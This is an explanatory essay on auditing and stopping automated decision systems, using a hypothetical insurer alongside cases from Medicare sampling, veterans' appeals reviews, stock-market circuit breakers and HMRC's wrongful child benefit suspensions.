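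Payment-fraud teams estimate how many legitimate payments they block by letting through a small random share of the payments they would normally block. Suppose a card processor's system would block 10,000 payments a day, averaging $80 each, and the processor lets a random 100 of them through. Over the following weeks, cardholders report 60 of those as fraudulent. So about 40% of the payments the system would block, or 4,000 a day, are legitimate, with a plausible range of 3,000 to 5,000. The fraud costs 60 × $80 = $4,800 for each day of the experiment, which may be worthwhile if the processor discovers that it has been turning away thousands of honest customers.

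The processor can reduce the cost by letting through one in ten borderline payments but only one in 1,000 of the most suspicious. It must then weight each payment by 10 or 1,000, so a single honest customer in the second group changes the estimate by 1,000. It could also restrict the experiment to payments under $200, but would then learn nothing about larger ones. Sometimes the experiment would do too much harm to run at all. For example, a platform can't publish a random sample of the posts that its system identifies as child abuse.

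### Second readings of cervical smears

American laboratories have long audited negative results. When a technician sees nothing abnormal in a cervical smear, the woman usually gets no further tests, so a missed abnormality can go unnoticed for years. A federal rule requires laboratories to re-read at least 10% of the cases their staff judge negative, and to finish doing so before reporting the results. Where possible, the selection must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from women at above-average risk. The technicians are not supposed to know in advance which slides will get a second reading.

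The rule is more useful for measuring a laboratory's error rate than for protecting patients. Suppose a laboratory reads 50,000 smears a year as negative and 150 of these contain a missed abnormality. A random 10% sample will include about 15 of them. If the recheck finds all 15, the laboratory will have a fair estimate of its error rate, but the other 135 women will still receive the wrong result.

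The number is also too small to judge individual technicians. If ten people share the work equally, each has 500 slides re-read a year, and those slides include an average of 1.5 missed abnormalities. Someone who misses twice as many would average three, but about one in five ordinary technicians would have three or more by chance.

Selecting high-risk women increases the number of errors found, but the laboratory must then keep high-risk and random cases separate when it calculates a rate. New York's health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), proposed a similar mixture. Its proposal also counts second readings towards the limit on how many slides a person may examine, which should discourage rushing.

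Audit findings depend heavily on which slides reviewers re-read. The CDC, the US public health agency, lists results from several laboratories. One laboratory checked 3,962 smears over a year, some chosen at random and others targeted, and reported an error rate of 0.28%, or about 11 slides. Another re-read 351 negative smears from 143 women who were diagnosed with a high-grade abnormality within five years, and reported an error rate of 70.7%. The two laboratories may have counted different things as errors, and reviewers who know that a woman later became ill will look harder and interpret doubtful cells differently. Most of the gap is probably real, though, because the second group contains only women who turned out to have a serious abnormality. The first figure is closer to the error rate among all negative smears, while the second is closer to the share of abnormalities that the laboratory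 missed.

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a machine called AutoPap for the first reading of smears. It scores every slide, and the laboratory may file the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative without anyone looking at them. The 10% rule refers to cases that qualified people have judged negative, so it does not obviously cover these slides. Trials in which people also read the slides gave good evidence for clearing them with the machine as it was then, but a laboratory might later change its stain or have a worn camera. A laboratory that cleared 25,000 slides a year this way could have people read a random 1,000 of them. If they found no abnormalities, then by the rule of three, up to 75 could still have been missed among the 25,000.

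### Medicare's yearly sample

Medicare has measured its improper payments by sampling since 1996. The first samples contained about 6,000 claims, enough for a national rate but not for separate rates by type of service or provider, according to CMS. The agency later enlarged the sample. Starting with the 2025 report, it cut the sample from 50,000 to 37,500 claims a year, according to the medical coders' association AAPC. An independent contractor requests the medical records for each sampled claim and checks whether Medicare should have paid it. In fiscal 2026, the improper-payment rate for traditional Medicare, measured as a share of dollars rather than claims, was 7.32%, or $33.96 billion, according to Hospice News' *Improper Fee-For-Service Medicare Payments Rise to $33B* (2026).

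The rate had been 6.55% the year before, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 7.2%, according to CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data*. If the new estimate is about as precise, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate had not changed, so the increase may not mean that Medicare's payments got worse. The decline from 12.09% in 2015 to 6.26% in 2021 is far too large to explain by chance.

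A simple random sample of 37,500 equally expensive claims would have produced a much narrower interval, roughly a quarter of a percentage point either side of the estimate. The actual interval is about as wide as 5,600 such claims would give. The main reason is probably that a hospital stay can cost hundreds of times as much as a blood test, so a few expensive errors can move the rate. An insurer will probably need a bigger sample to estimate how much money it loses than to count mistakes.

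Medicare's rate also includes underpayments and claims for which the provider never sent the records. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes 77.17% of Medicaid's improper payments in fiscal 2025 to insufficient documentation. The insurer's auditors would do better to use three verdicts: owed, not owed and impossible to tell. If they find six errors in 300 and four are missing documents, they have shown at most two decisions to be wrong.

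A random sample is also poor at detecting organised fraud. In 2007 CMS pointed out that reviewers who see one randomly chosen claim often can't see the provider's billing pattern. A supplier that submitted 100,000 false claims among Medicare's billion would have about four in the sample, and each might come with a convincing forged prescription. The surge in catheter billing was obvious from claims under two codes, without any medical files. Auditing is better at finding errors that are common but spread thinly, which hardly show up in billing totals.

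Small audit samples give imprecise error rates. Oklahoma's Medicaid agency reported an error rate of 0.15% for 2025, compared with a national average of 6.12%. The auditors reviewed 288 claims and 125 eligibility decisions and found one claim in error, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). One error in 288 claims is compatible with a rate of about 1.6%, ignoring differences in payment size. Oklahoma could therefore reasonably say that its rate was well below average, but the sample was too small to establish the 0.15% figure.

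CMS awarded a $109 million contract to support the Medicare audit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Messick*. If the contract runs for five years, that is about $22 million a year, or about $580 per sampled claim, for a programme that spends over $400 billion. Reviewing every claim at that price would cost more than Medicare pays out.

### High accuracy at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

CMS also reports its audit result as an "accuracy rate", which was 93.45% in its *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025). The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides veterans' appeals over benefits such as disability payments, claimed almost the same rate, 94%, for 2018.

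For nearly 15 years, the Board picked 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions at random and had a team of lawyers review them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions a higher court would send back.

The programme randomly chose which drafts the lawyers reviewed, so it was also an experiment. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board or sent a case back, which suggests that the lawyers were not finding and fixing the errors that mattered in court.

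The court returned most of the decisions it reviewed, while the Board reported that more than nine in ten of its decisions were correct. This difference alone proves little, because appealed cases are not a random sample. The experiment provides much stronger evidence, because its reviewed and unreviewed groups had the same mix of cases.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's two purposes conflicted, rather than that the lawyers were bad at spotting errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the Board's accuracy rate, so a narrow definition of error made the Board look better. David Ames, one of the researchers, had seen the programme from the inside and called its result "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

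The Board's output rose from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), disputes that the Board could have been 94% accurate at that pace. The rapid increase would have been a good reason to have someone outside the Board check its definition of an error, though it doesn't prove that quality fell. In a later review, GAO found that the Board was still checking a monthly random sample for error types it had defined itself. The Board also tracked what happened to its decisions in court, but had not fully assessed what caused the common errors.

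An insurer could run the same experiment by auditing a random sample of denials, correcting the errors found before sending the letters, and comparing appeals from that group with appeals from the rest. If patients in the audited group won appeals just as often, the auditors would be missing the errors that get denials overturned. Patients don't appeal paid claims, so those audits need a different comparison, such as having outside experts review some of the same files.

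### From an audit result to a tripwire

US law requires a federal programme's improper-payment rate, as estimated by audits, to be below 10%. Medicare's estimate has been below that limit since 2017. That year it was 9.51%, with an interval from 8.9% to 10.1%, so Medicare passed even though its true rate might have been just over the limit.

An operator has to decide which end of the interval the tripwire should use. Suppose the insurer will not tolerate more than 4% wrong payments. If it stops the system only when the whole interval is above 4%, it needs to find at least 20 errors in a sample of 300 (6.7%), or nine in a sample of 100 (9%). Auditing less would therefore make the breaker less likely to trip, which gives a manager who wants to keep the system running an incentive to audit less.

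The insurer can reverse this by letting the system run only while the whole interval is below 4%. Six errors in 300 would then be too many, because the interval extends to 4.3%. Twelve errors in 600 is also a 2% error rate, but the interval ends at about 3.5%, so the system may continue. The manager now has a reason to pay for more audits. This rule will sometimes stop a good system, so it suits decisions where a wrong payment is much worse than a delay.

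A separate tripwire can detect a sudden change in the error rate. If 2% of payments are normally wrong, 300 daily audits find six errors on average. Stopping at 15 errors in one day would cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the tripwire would take between four and five days on average to trip, and the insurer would make about 1,600 extra wrong payments in the meantime. A cumulative sum of the daily errors would detect the increase somewhat faster. If the insurer oversamples risky claims, it should chart each group separately or use the weighted estimate. Otherwise, auditing more equipment claims could trip the breaker even though the system's decisions had not changed.

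These delays start only after the experts reach their verdicts. Medicare gives providers 45 days to send the records, and sometimes more. At that pace, the insurer would take about seven weeks to detect the doubled error rate and would make roughly 18,000 extra wrong payments. The insurer can shorten the wait by sampling claims as soon as the system decides them and requesting the files the same day. Medicare's fiscal 2026 rate appeared in November 2026 and covered claims from July 2024 to June 2025, so a fault that began in July 2024 could have continued for 28 months before it affected the published figure.

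## What should happen when a tripwire is breached?

In the earlier example of a faulty update that causes 480 extra wrongful denials a day, an automatic stop would prevent the 120 that occur during the six hours an engineer takes to confirm the fault. But it would also stop the system for false alarms, and each six-hour stop delays 5,000 claims by up to six hours. If half of all alarms are false, preventing 120 wrongful denials takes two stops on average and delays 10,000 claims, or about 83 for each denial prevented. Those delays are worth accepting if patients are waiting for refunds, but much harder to justify if a hospital is waiting to hear whether it may operate.

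American exchanges use both methods. When share prices fall far enough, trading in all shares stops automatically. The futures exchange CME instead waits for New York Stock Exchange staff to announce the halt on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands during those delays, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The exchanges and the brokers' regulator FINRA wrote the report with advice from trading firms.

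A short automatic wait is a useful compromise. Each American share has an allowed price band, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. If the quoted price sticks at the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to resolve this before the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017) found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that most such cases ended within the 15 seconds. The insurer could similarly hold its claims for half an hour while an engineer looks at the figures, and keep holding them if nobody responds.

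### How much to stop

If all 480 extra denials are for dental care, and dental claims make up 1,500 of the daily 20,000, the insurer can stop the dental claims and let the rest through. This works only if the fault is confined to dental claims, and it may have shown up there first.

If an update caused the fault, restoring the previous version is usually even less disruptive, because that version can keep deciding claims. Restoring it won't help if the fault is in the incoming data. The old version also has to work with everything else that has changed since, and at Knight Capital removing the new code made the losses worse.

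The insurer could also leave the system running with a cap of 2,000 automatic denials a day and send the rest to staff. The cap would return the daily count to a normal level, but it wouldn't pick out the 580 of the 2,480 denials that are now wrong. If the wrong denials are spread evenly through the day, about 470 of them would fall within the first 2,000 and still go out. Slowing the system to half speed has the same weakness, since it halves the wrongful denials per hour along with everything else. Caps and slowdowns work far better against a runaway fault like Knight's, where almost every extra action was wrong.

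In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose a graded response for AI systems that run operations such as supply chains. A first breach narrows what the system may do, and a persistent one switches it to a conservative policy. In a sustained high-risk state, a person must authorise each action. They also want designers to plan the fallback in advance and take reviewers' workload into account when setting thresholds.

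### What happens to the stopped claims

The main difficulty with holding claims for human review is the workload. Suppose the insurer has 50 trained reviewers who each work eight hours a day and take 20 minutes per file. Together they decide 1,200 claims a day. If the insurer holds all 20,000 claims that arrive each day, the queue grows by 18,800 a day and reaches 94,000 after five days. Even if no more claims arrived, the reviewers would need about 78 more working days to clear it. Keeping up with new claims would take about 833 reviewers.

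The alternatives also have drawbacks. The table compares them for one day of the fault, using the audit's estimate that the insurer also pays 360 claims a day it doesn't owe, and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Treatment of one day's 20,000 claims | Valid claims denied | Bad claims paid | Claims still waiting at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the faulty system running | 580 | 360 | 0 |
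| Pay everything | 0 | 2,260 | 0 |
| Refuse everything | 17,740 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold everything for the 50 reviewers | 0 | 0 | 18,800 |
| Pay what the system approves, hold what it denies | 0 | 360 | 1,280 |

Refusing every claim during a stop does far more harm than the fault. Paying every claim costs about $450,000 a day in bad claims, at $200 each. That cost would rise if people learned of the policy, because someone could submit a flood of false claims to trip the breaker on purpose and then collect.

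Holding only the denials is the best choice here because the fault affects only denials. About 100 reviewers could keep up with them. If a fault made the system pay too much, the insurer should instead hold the payments, perhaps starting with the largest. The fallback should therefore depend on which tripwire was breached.

A long queue is less serious after a false alarm, because the system can process the held claims itself once someone restarts it. Reviewers have to clear the queue by hand only if nobody can repair the system.

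### The three-state software breaker

The software circuit breaker, from Michael Nygard's *Release It* (2007), has a standard procedure for stopping and restarting calls to a remote service, such as a credit card checker. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that calls go through.

While the breaker is closed, it passes each call to the service and counts failures. In the example in Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*, five failures in a row open it, and any success resets the count. An open breaker rejects every call immediately, so the caller avoids a long wait and the service has time to recover. After a set interval, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one call through as a trial. The breaker closes if the call succeeds; otherwise, the interval starts again. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker closes only after a set number of successes in a row.

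Breakers that trip on a failure rate instead of a count need a minimum number of cases. According to the *Circuit Breaker* chapter of the Spring Cloud documentation, Netflix's Hystrix library by default trips only when more than 20 requests arrive within ten seconds and over half of them fail. The insurer needs a similar rule for its hourly figures. If only two claims arrive between three and four in the morning, there is a 19% chance that it denies at least one, which would make that hour's denial rate at least 50%.

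This design fits automated decisions poorly because a wrong decision, unlike a failed call, doesn't return an error. If the insurer's breaker let 20 claims through as a trial, the faulty system would decide all 20 without an error and the breaker would close. Even if experts reviewed all 20 immediately, there is a 61% chance that they would see no affected claims, because the fault affects only 2.4% of claims. The insurer would need a trial of about 125 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. An automatic restart is reasonable for a fault that the system can detect by itself, such as a lost connection to the file store, but after a rise in denials a person has to judge the trial.

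Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes circuit breakers in the system that tests the company's new code. When a service that the tests depend on is overloaded, the breakers postpone some tests and drop others that are no longer needed, such as tests of code that a programmer has since replaced. Cascading failures had been common in Slack's internal tools, but Slack reports none in the two years after it introduced the breakers. It made other changes in the same period, so the breakers may not account for all of the improvement.

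If Slack's monitoring fails, its breakers stay closed and the tests continue, which is sensible when the worst result is an unreliable test. An insurer whose monitoring failed could keep paying claims but hold its denials until the monitoring was working again.

### What trading halts cost

Stock exchanges have the best public record of automatic stops. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither halt can happen more than once a day or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

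The index breached the 7% threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March it did so one second after the official opening, before most of its shares had opened on their main exchange. All of its shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The index then fell further on all four days. The largest fall was on 16 March, when it reached 12.18% below the previous day's close.

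The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became steadier after trading resumed, but they usually do after the first minutes of the day, and nobody knows how those four days would have gone without a halt. The exchanges were also judging their own mechanism. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Chen, an MIT finance professor who studied the same period, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them. Investors lost only an hour of trading in total.

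Halts in individual securities went much worse on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices are supposed to follow those of the shares they hold. But many of those shares weren't trading on their main exchange. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to the summary of the SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Traders therefore had less information for pricing the funds. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the fund halts to a spike in trading just as other traders were withdrawing their offers.

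The restart rules at one exchange, NYSE Arca, then prolonged the trouble by limiting how far a fund's price could move when trading resumed. A fund whose price had fallen much too low couldn't recover quickly, which may have caused further delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

The market-wide breaker didn't trip that morning. The official index fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't opened on the NYSE, which probably explains much of the difference. Delays in one part of the market had distorted the figure used to decide whether to halt all of it. An insurer can distort its own denial figures in the same way. If it put a large clinic's 4,000 routine claims on hold, the share of claims denied would rise just as it did when those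 claims went missing, and trip the breaker for everyone else.

China's market-wide breaker lasted four days. From the start of January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. The rule applied to rises as well as falls, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the index fell 7% on Monday 4 January and again on Thursday 7 January, when the market closed after 13 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. According to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect".

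### Does a nearby threshold attract trading?

Many investors thought the Chinese rule had caused a rush to sell before the market closed, which economists call the magnet effect. In a model by Chen and three colleagues, which Vereckey describes, investors who can't sell during a halt are stuck with whatever risk they hold, so some sell beforehand. This pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell. In American futures data from 2013 to 2020, price volatility, trading and the likelihood of large falls all increased when the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts.

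The point is hard to prove with American data, because the first threshold is always 7% below the previous close. A market near that threshold has just fallen a long way, and markets tend to be more volatile after a large fall whether or not they have a circuit breaker.

The exchanges' working group sees no evidence of a magnet at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% but reversed before reaching the first threshold, and on 16 March it reversed just short of the second. A few days like these show that the pull isn't irresistible, but there could still be a moderate one. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, examined trades and quotes around the March halts and found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before them. This is more direct evidence against a magnet, but the federation also has an interest in the answer. Research on China's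 older limits for individual shares doesn't settle the matter either. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier findings on whether those limits work as conflicting.

These findings could all be right if the effect depends on how much a halt harms the people caught in it. Missing 15 minutes of trading is a nuisance, but people may accept almost any loss to avoid being unable to sell until the next day. In China, only two percentage points separated the thresholds for the short halt and the day-long one. The United States had a similar arrangement on 27 October 1997, when the first halt came at a fall of 4.5% and the second, at about 7%, closed the market for the day. The market reached the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. The working group reports a belief at the time that having the thresholds so close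 together may have added to the selling. It draws no conclusion about today's 20% threshold, which also ends trading for the day but which the market has never come near.

For other operators, the danger depends on whether the people affected can anticipate a breach. Patients don't know the insurer's share of denials and couldn't do much about it if they did. But if the insurer told clinics that it would freeze payments once the day's total reached $6 million, they would all submit their bills early in the morning.

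### When to restart

The insurer should find out what caused the breach before restarting. Even if the figures return to normal, the faulty update may still be in place and could mishandle the next batch of unusual claims. If a thorough search finds no cause, the alarm may have been due to chance, but the insurer should still restart as cautiously as if there had been a fault.

The insurer can test the repair on the 20,000 held claims by running both the repaired and the faulty version on them without sending out any decisions. Expert reviewers then read the claims on which the two versions give different decisions. If the repair works, there should be about 480 of these, and the repaired version should be right about nearly all of them. Reading them takes the 50 reviewers less than half a day. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the other claims, because the two versions may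 share a fault.

After that, the insurer can release a small, capped flow of 1,000 claims a day, as the British tax authority HMRC did when it restarted its checks on child benefit. The usual chart is not sensitive enough at this volume. About 100 denials per 1,000 claims are normal, and the three-sigma limit is 128. The fault would raise the average to only 124, so the chart would miss it about two days in three. Reading every denial is much more reliable and takes five or six people, who would find about five wrongful denials on a normal day and 29 if the fault remained. After a few good days, the insurer can raise the cap.

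### Correcting past decisions

Stopping the automated decisions doesn't help people who have already received a wrong one. In the original example, the insurer sent out about 3,100 denials during the 30 hours the fault ran. The fault caused around 600 of these, and another 125 were the usual mistakes. Since few of the wrongly denied patients would appeal, the insurer can't rely on appeals to find them.

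The insurer should run the repaired system on every claim it has decided since the fault began, which may have been long before the tripwire was breached. Alternatively, staff could read all 3,100 denials in under three days. Either method requires a record of which version decided each claim and what information it had at the time. The insurer can pay wrongly denied claims at once. If the fault also caused wrong payments, a person should check each case before anyone demands the money back, since a second mistake would harm someone who had done nothing wrong.

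Exchanges correct past trades by cancelling them. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges and FINRA then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. A fixed threshold is quick to apply, but a seller who had accepted a price 59% lower got nothing back. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. Better halts don't always reduce cancellations. Moise and Flaherty found no overall fall after price bands replaced an earlier, cruder halt for individual shares.

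### Who may stop the system

Whoever sees the alarm needs to be able to stop the system without waiting for a manager. Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset breakers by hand. Restarting is less urgent, so the insurer could let any engineer on duty stop the system but require two people to restart it or change a threshold. Slack's breakers also have a bypass, which lets every request through. Any breaker may need one in case the breaker itself is faulty, but a bypass is also the easiest way to get rid of an inconvenient alarm, so somebody independent should review each use.

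Formal authority to stop a system isn't much use if people are penalized for missing targets when they use it. A manager with a target of 600,000 claims a month loses about 3% of that total by stopping for a day. The next report will show that loss, but not the 480 wrongful denials the stop prevented. If the alarm turns out to be false, everyone knows who stopped the system, whereas a manager who ignores a real fault may never hear of it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were rewarded for meeting targets for issuing debt notices, so anyone who paused to check a suspicious batch would have fallen behind.

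An automatic stop partly solves this problem, because nobody has to take the blame for it. Where a person decides whether to stop, the insurer can exclude the days of a stop from the processing target and not count decisions that it later reverses. Dai and colleagues would assign responsibility for each kind of alarm in advance and log what triggered it, what was done and why. The log should also include decisions not to stop. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stop them, but that power doesn't remove the incentive to keep a system running when their bonus depends on it.

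### Practising the stop

American exchanges rehearse their market-wide halts four times a year, and each must take part in at least two of the tests. In 2019, while preparing the first test of how to reopen the day after a 20% fall, they found that the main exchanges planned to reopen in different ways, and that one of the systems that distribute prices would have rejected their closing prices during the halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four real halts. The first halt still caused some confusion about how each exchange handled orders. Trading reopened fastest after the fourth, and the working group attributes this partly to practice.

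The insurer can begin with alarms that stop nothing, as Slack did, and count the false ones. It can then stop one clinic's claims for an hour on a quiet day. Somebody should measure how long the stop takes, look for claims that got through, and check that every held claim leaves the queue exactly once. At least one drill should take place at night, with whoever is on duty.

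## Would a tripwire have stopped the British child benefit suspensions sooner?

Between August and October 2025, HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. By April 2026 it had confirmed that 59% of them were entitled to the money and 38% were not. These figures come from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. With the report's weekly counts of new cases and phone calls, we can test whether a control chart would have raised the alarm before HMRC did.

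HMRC says that its staff, not an automated process, opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But the staff suspended payments before seeing any evidence from the claimants, and without checking the payroll records that would have cleared many of them. One flaw in the procedure therefore affected thousands of cases in the same way, as a faulty software update would.

### What changed after the pilot

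Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but after the first claim most don't have to confirm anything until the child turns 16. HMRC can therefore keep paying for years after a family has emigrated.

In 2024 HMRC ran a pilot to find such families. It sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger data and returned those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The data were known to include people who had booked a flight and never taken it, and to omit anyone who came home by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore checked the 4,183 matches against PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax, and dropped 527 (13%) because the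 claimant still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks.

The pilot succeeded in finding ineligible claims. But the other 39%, or 1,411 claimants, also lost their payments for a time. With a tripwire based on the pilot, about two wrongful suspensions in every five would have counted as normal.

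For the wider rollout, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they were not available in time. It considered the PAYE check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them, so at a workshop in May 2025 it decided to move the check to the end of the process, long after the suspension. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, said the aim was to "streamline the process", according to the transcript of a Treasury Committee hearing, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026). HMRC also gave people who had travelled to most European countries a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. The third change was accidental, because the Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

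HMRC could have predicted much of the harm without any monitoring. At the pilot's rate of 13%, dropping the PAYE check would mean suspending payments to about 3,000 people who were working in the UK. A simpler version of the check later cleared 5,327 claimants, or 22%. The longer travel period may explain the difference, since someone who spent part of 2021 abroad had plenty of time to come home and find a job.

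The missing check does not explain all the wrongful suspensions. Excluding those 5,327 claimants, 8,829 of the remaining 18,467, or 48%, were still found eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claimants in the rollout to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents. If so, some people who had moved abroad may have kept the benefit. HMRC probably also ended some eligible people's benefit, because it did so for anyone who did not reply. In the pilot, appeals overturned about 14% of the findings of ineligibility, according to *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article from the Northern Irish news site The Detail.

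### Fifteen weeks of phone calls

HMRC had no target for claimants' experience of the process, but it did count their calls. The first four columns of the table come from HMRC's unaudited records, which the National Audit Office published. These columns include about 370 enquiries from the end of October in which HMRC did not suspend the payment first.

| Week starting | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls as a share of active enquiries | Cumulative sum |
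|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 219 | 219 | 1 | 0.5% | – |
| 4 August | 431 | 646 | 14 | 2.2% | – |
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8% | 0.7 |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2% | 1.2 |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6% | 0.4 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8% | 0 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0% | 0 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3% | 0 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7% | 0 |
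| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0% | 2.3 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9% | 8.5 |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0% | 12.3 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 18.7% | 17.3 |

Neither HMRC nor the auditors calculated the cumulative sum. It is a retrospective test, and its baseline was chosen knowing that calls rose in October, which makes the chart look better than it should. The baseline covers the seven weeks from 11 August to 22 September and leaves out the first two weeks, when many letters had probably not arrived. Over those seven weeks, calls averaged 7.2% of active enquiries, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points.

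A limit three standard deviations above that average would be 13.4%. The week of 29 September and the next three weeks fall just short of it, so the limit trips only in the week of 27 October, when HMRC was already stopping. The cumulative sum, with the hypothetical insurer's settings (k = 0.5 and h = 5), adds up these near misses and trips in the week of 13 October.

HMRC learned of the problem at about the same time. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) dates this to mid-October in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, and the auditors link it to the rising number of calls. A weekly figure is complete only at the end of the week, so the chart would have tripped on 19 October, if anything a few days after HMRC's staff had noticed the problem.

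An operator who assumed that calls vary only by chance would have set a much tighter limit. Across the baseline weeks there were 1,024 calls for 14,882 active enquiries (counting each enquiry once for every week it was open), or 6.9%. With 8,668 active enquiries, the simple formula gives a three-sigma limit of 7.7%, far below the 13.0% in the week of 29 September. That alarm would have come two weeks before the cumulative sum's. But the same formula would have raised alarms in the weeks of 11 and 18 August, after which the call rate fell by about half without any intervention. (With a baseline of 7.2%, both weeks fall just below the limit.) Staff who had investigated two such alarms in August might well have ignored the one in October.

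The result also depends on the choice of baseline and denominator. If the baseline includes the first two weeks, the cumulative sum trips a week later. An operator might reasonably divide each week's calls by the number of enquiries opened the week before, since people tend to phone soon after they receive a letter. On that measure the rate was 62% in the week of 8 September, slightly higher than in any week of October, and a cumulative sum with the same settings trips only in November.

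None of these charts measures the fault, which was there from the first week. HMRC suspended eligible claimants in August too, so the baseline describes a faulty process, and the August alarms were false only in the sense that nothing had changed. The number of people phoning about the problem rose in October, but the counts don't show why. Child benefit usually arrives every four weeks, so some claimants may have called only when a payment didn't arrive. Press coverage from mid-October may have prompted others to call.

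### Two more weeks of suspensions

HMRC kept opening enquiries after it became aware of the problem. It opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and Tomlinson says HMRC told ministers late that month. The following table shows how many suspensions an immediate stop would have prevented, assuming that 59% of the claimants in each batch were eligible.

| Tripwire on calls | End of the week in which it trips | Later suspensions | Eligible claimants among them |
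|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that allows only for chance, ignoring the August alarms | 5 October | 14,200 | 8,400 |
| Cumulative sum | 19 October | 5,600 | 3,300 |
| Three-sigma limit | 2 November | 0 | 0 |

The cumulative sum would have helped only if its alarm on 19 October had automatically halted new enquiries. Managers already knew what the alarm would have shown, but a halt would have spared about 3,300 eligible claimants the suspension. A false alarm would have cost very little, because most of these claims had been running for months or years and another week of payments to an ineligible family with two children costs about £45.

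The stop at the end of October was late, but it still prevented a good deal of harm. The Home Office had returned 40,537 matches, and HMRC had removed 2,077 of them in other checks. HMRC had not yet started on more than 14,000 of the remaining cases, and it postponed those until it had changed the process.

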